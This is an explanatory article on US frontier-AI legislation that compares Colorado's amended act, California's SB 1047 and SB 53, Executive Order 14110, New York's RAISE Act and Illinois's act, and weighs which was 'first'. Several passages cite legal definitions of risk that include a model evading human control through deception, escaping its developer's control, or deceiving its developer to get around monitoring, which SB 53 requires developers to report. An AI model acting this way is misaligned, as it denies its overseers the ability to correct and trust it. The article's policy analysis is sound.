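Under a literal reading of the new act, however, the 2024 duties came into force on 30 June 2026 and remain in force until the end of the year. Section 5 of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) makes the act effective on 1 January 2027, except for a few provisions, such as instructions to the Attorney General to write rules, that took effect on passage. The repeal of the 2024 duties is not among those exceptions. The official record lists 14 May 2026 as the effective date, which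 would support the law firms' view, but a date in a summary table can't override the act.

Lawmakers probably did not want that, since they were working to replace the law before its June deadline. It has also made little practical difference, because only the Attorney General can enforce the 2024 law and he has agreed not to. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in early October that enforcement was still suspended. Colorado had therefore not enforced its 2024 duties, though they may still have been legally binding.

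The replacement is considerably lighter. Duball's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency* reports that it drops the duty of care, the risk programs and the impact assessments. Companies must still tell people when automated technology will materially influence a consequential decision, and explain its role within 30 days of an adverse result. People can still correct wrong data and ask for human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The 200-person employer would still have to give notices, but most of its other paperwork would go. The laboratory's obligations are also clearer, because a developer must make disclosures only if it marketed, configured or licensed a system to influence such decisions.

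These duties start on 1 January 2027, but enforcement may start later. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) notes that the agreed stay also covers the replacement law, and that xAI has 28 days after the state finishes its rules to request an injunction. The Attorney General postponed work on the rules during the legislative session and scheduled a hearing on his draft for 26 October. If he adopts the rules on the last permitted day, 1 January, xAI will have until 29 January to file, and the stay will continue until two weeks after the court's decision.

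## Which law was the first to regulate frontier models?

California's SB 53 was the first state law on the safety of frontier models. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. If he had signed SB 1047, it would have been the first, and its duties would have started to apply a year before SB 53's.

No state law regulating frontier models before California's SB 53 has come to light. Law firms that advise AI companies track such laws, and they count SB 53 as the first. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes Illinois as the third state to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, after California and New York. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) gives the same order. Both firms could have missed an obscure statute, but probably not one that bound the largest AI companies.

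The narrow claim about SB 1047 therefore holds for state laws. It is weaker if federal rules count, because President Joe Biden had ordered a reporting requirement for the same class of models eleven months before the veto.

### The federal reporting rule

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and it can bind private companies only if an existing law gives the president that power. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center at George Mason University describes as a Cold War law giving presidents powers to ensure the nation's defense.

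*Executive Order 14110* (2023), printed in the Federal Register, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies developing or intending to develop "dual-use foundation models". These were broadly applicable models, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. SB 1047's critical harms included many of the same risks.

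Companies had to tell the federal government about:

- any training under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated threats;
- who owned and held a model's weights, and how they secured them;
- how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behavior, and what the company did to make it safer.

Until Commerce set its own criteria, the rule applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second. SB 1047 used both numbers, and its drafters probably took them from the order. The order also set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A lower threshold like this was one way to deal with the small, specialized models that worried Newsom, but neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 included one.

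The relevant section of the order expressly required only reporting, although the Mercatus Center writes that the order imposed "testing and reporting requirements". A company that had never tested whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon had no results to report. The section also did not prohibit companies from releasing a model that did badly in the tests.

Commerce had until 28 January 2024, eight months before the veto, to impose the requirement. Companies may have filed their first reports later. AP reported that no existing model met SB 1047's thresholds, which suggests that few finished models, if any, fell under the federal rule by then. But the rule also covered planned training, so a company preparing a larger model could already have had something to report.

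President Donald Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The reporting rule had lasted less than a year. SB 1047 would have been in effect for 19 days by then, and Trump could not have repealed it by executive order.

The order therefore counts against calling SB 1047 the first US rules on frontier models, but not against calling it the first statute (a law passed by a legislature). Congress had passed no statute on frontier models, and the order relied on one decades older than the models. AP's opening sentence called SB 1047's provisions the first "safety measures" for large models, which is open to challenge if a duty to report test results is a safety measure. AP's more cautious phrase, "some of the first regulations", is consistent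 with the order.

Wiener's statement on the veto has a similar problem. He said that AI companies now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". This is literally defensible, because a duty to report doesn't restrict what a company may build or release. But he contrasted binding restrictions with voluntary commitments, and the federal reporting rule was neither. His description fitted federal policy better after Trump revoked the order. The Congressional Research Service notes that Trump's 2026 order on advanced models expands voluntary oversight but stops short of formal licensing.

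### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 defines two tiers of developer. The enacted text, which the AI policy database AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 has no training-cost test.

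Frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model that covers details such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

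Large developers must also publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and then follow it. They must summarize their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a significant and foreseeable chance that a frontier model will help to cause, in a single incident, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

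The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" in its analysis for legislators, *SB 53* (2025). SB 53 does not require developers to be able to shut a model down or to undergo outside audits. It also does not ban the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk or require operators of computing clusters to identify their large customers. Lawmakers removed an earlier version's requirement for audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections.

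The main difference is that SB 53 sets no safety standard of its own. The committee wrote that developers need only explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. A large developer must keep its published promises, but it decides what to promise. A company with a vague framework will therefore comply more easily than one with specific commitments. Publication may counteract this, since rivals, journalists and employees can see which frameworks are vague.

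SB 53's incident reporting is also weaker than it looks, because three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. If someone stole a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft itself. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The fourth kind, which does not require harm, covers deception. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behavior. Senator Scott Wiener's office called this a "world-first requirement".

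SB 1047 would have applied in full to the laboratory in the earlier example, which spent $150 million on computing to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $15 million. Under SB 53, the laboratory's duties depend on its revenue. If it is a startup with sales of $50 million, it must publish the short report and disclose incidents, but it doesn't need a framework. If it belongs to a company with sales of $50 billion, it also needs a framework, but the maximum penalty is $1 million.

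SB 53 did not resolve all the objections in Newsom's veto message. It still covers only models with very high training compute, and the legislature conceded in its findings that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future. Its duties still don't depend on whether anyone uses the model in a high-risk setting such as a hospital. But the duties are much lighter than SB 1047's, and Newsom now had the evidence review he had asked for. Fei-Fei Li's working group published its final report in June 2025, and SB 53 drew on its recommendations.

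### The same label, a year later

Newsom described SB 53 as "the first-in-the-nation frontier AI safety legislation" in the press release on its signing, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California, 2025). The release also uses "first-in-the-nation" twice for the working group's report. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) quoted Newsom's description, and the law firm McGuireWoods used the phrase in a headline, *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025).

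These versions are more accurate than most of the 2024 headlines because they include the word "frontier". McGuireWoods was more careful still in its text, claiming only that no earlier *state* law had set safety and reporting rules for the most advanced AI, which allows for Biden's order. The law firm Steptoe called SB 53 the first AI safety act "to go into effect", but it left out "frontier", so its claim depends on the same narrow meaning of "AI safety" as the headlines about SB 1047.

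SiliconANGLE's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs landmark AI safety bill into law* (2025) kept the qualifier that many news reports had dropped in 2024. It noted that other states already had AI laws and that SB 53 "is said to be the first" to emphasize the safety of cutting-edge products. However, its opening sentence says that developers must meet "state-mandated safety standards", which SB 53 does not set.

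### Passed, signed and in effect

New York's legislature passed a bill to regulate frontier models, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, before California's passed SB 53. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it. New York would have had the first frontier law if Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the bill in the summer of 2025, but she did not sign it until December, after SB 53 had become law.

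| Measure | Passed | Signed | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 | 29 August 2024 | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | Never |
| New York, RAISE Act | June 2025 | 19 December 2025 | Due 1 January 2027 |
| California, SB 53 | 13 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 29 May 2026 | 6 July 2026 | Due 1 January 2027 |

LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) gives the date of SB 53's final vote, and the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert gives the date for Illinois. Introduction dates are a poor guide to which state started first. Illinois's SB 315 was introduced in January 2025, but it began as an amendment to the Predatory Loan Prevention Act.

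The bill New York passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It would have prohibited developers from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul signed it on condition that legislators amend it. The agreed amendments removed the ban, adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. They kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days.

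In *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026), Wiener's office wrote that the nation's first AI safety laws began with SB 53 and that New York "built on" it. That fairly describes the amended RAISE Act, but not the version New York's legislature passed three months before California's final vote.

Illinois followed in 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, sponsored in the House by Representative Daniel Didech. The House passed it 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July with representatives of the AI company Anthropic present, Capitol News Illinois (2026) reported. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). From then on, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and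 pay a fee to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and must report incidents within 72 hours.

The requirements to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit start a year later, on 1 January 2028. The radio company Audacy's reprint of the Capitol News Illinois story, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), uses "first-in-the-nation" only for the audit requirement. The label is correct for frontier developers if it means the first such requirement to become law, though California's legislature had passed one in SB 1047 almost two years earlier. The Illinois auditors will check whether a developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and transparency rules and whether its internal controls are adequate, but they won't have to certify that its models are safe to release.
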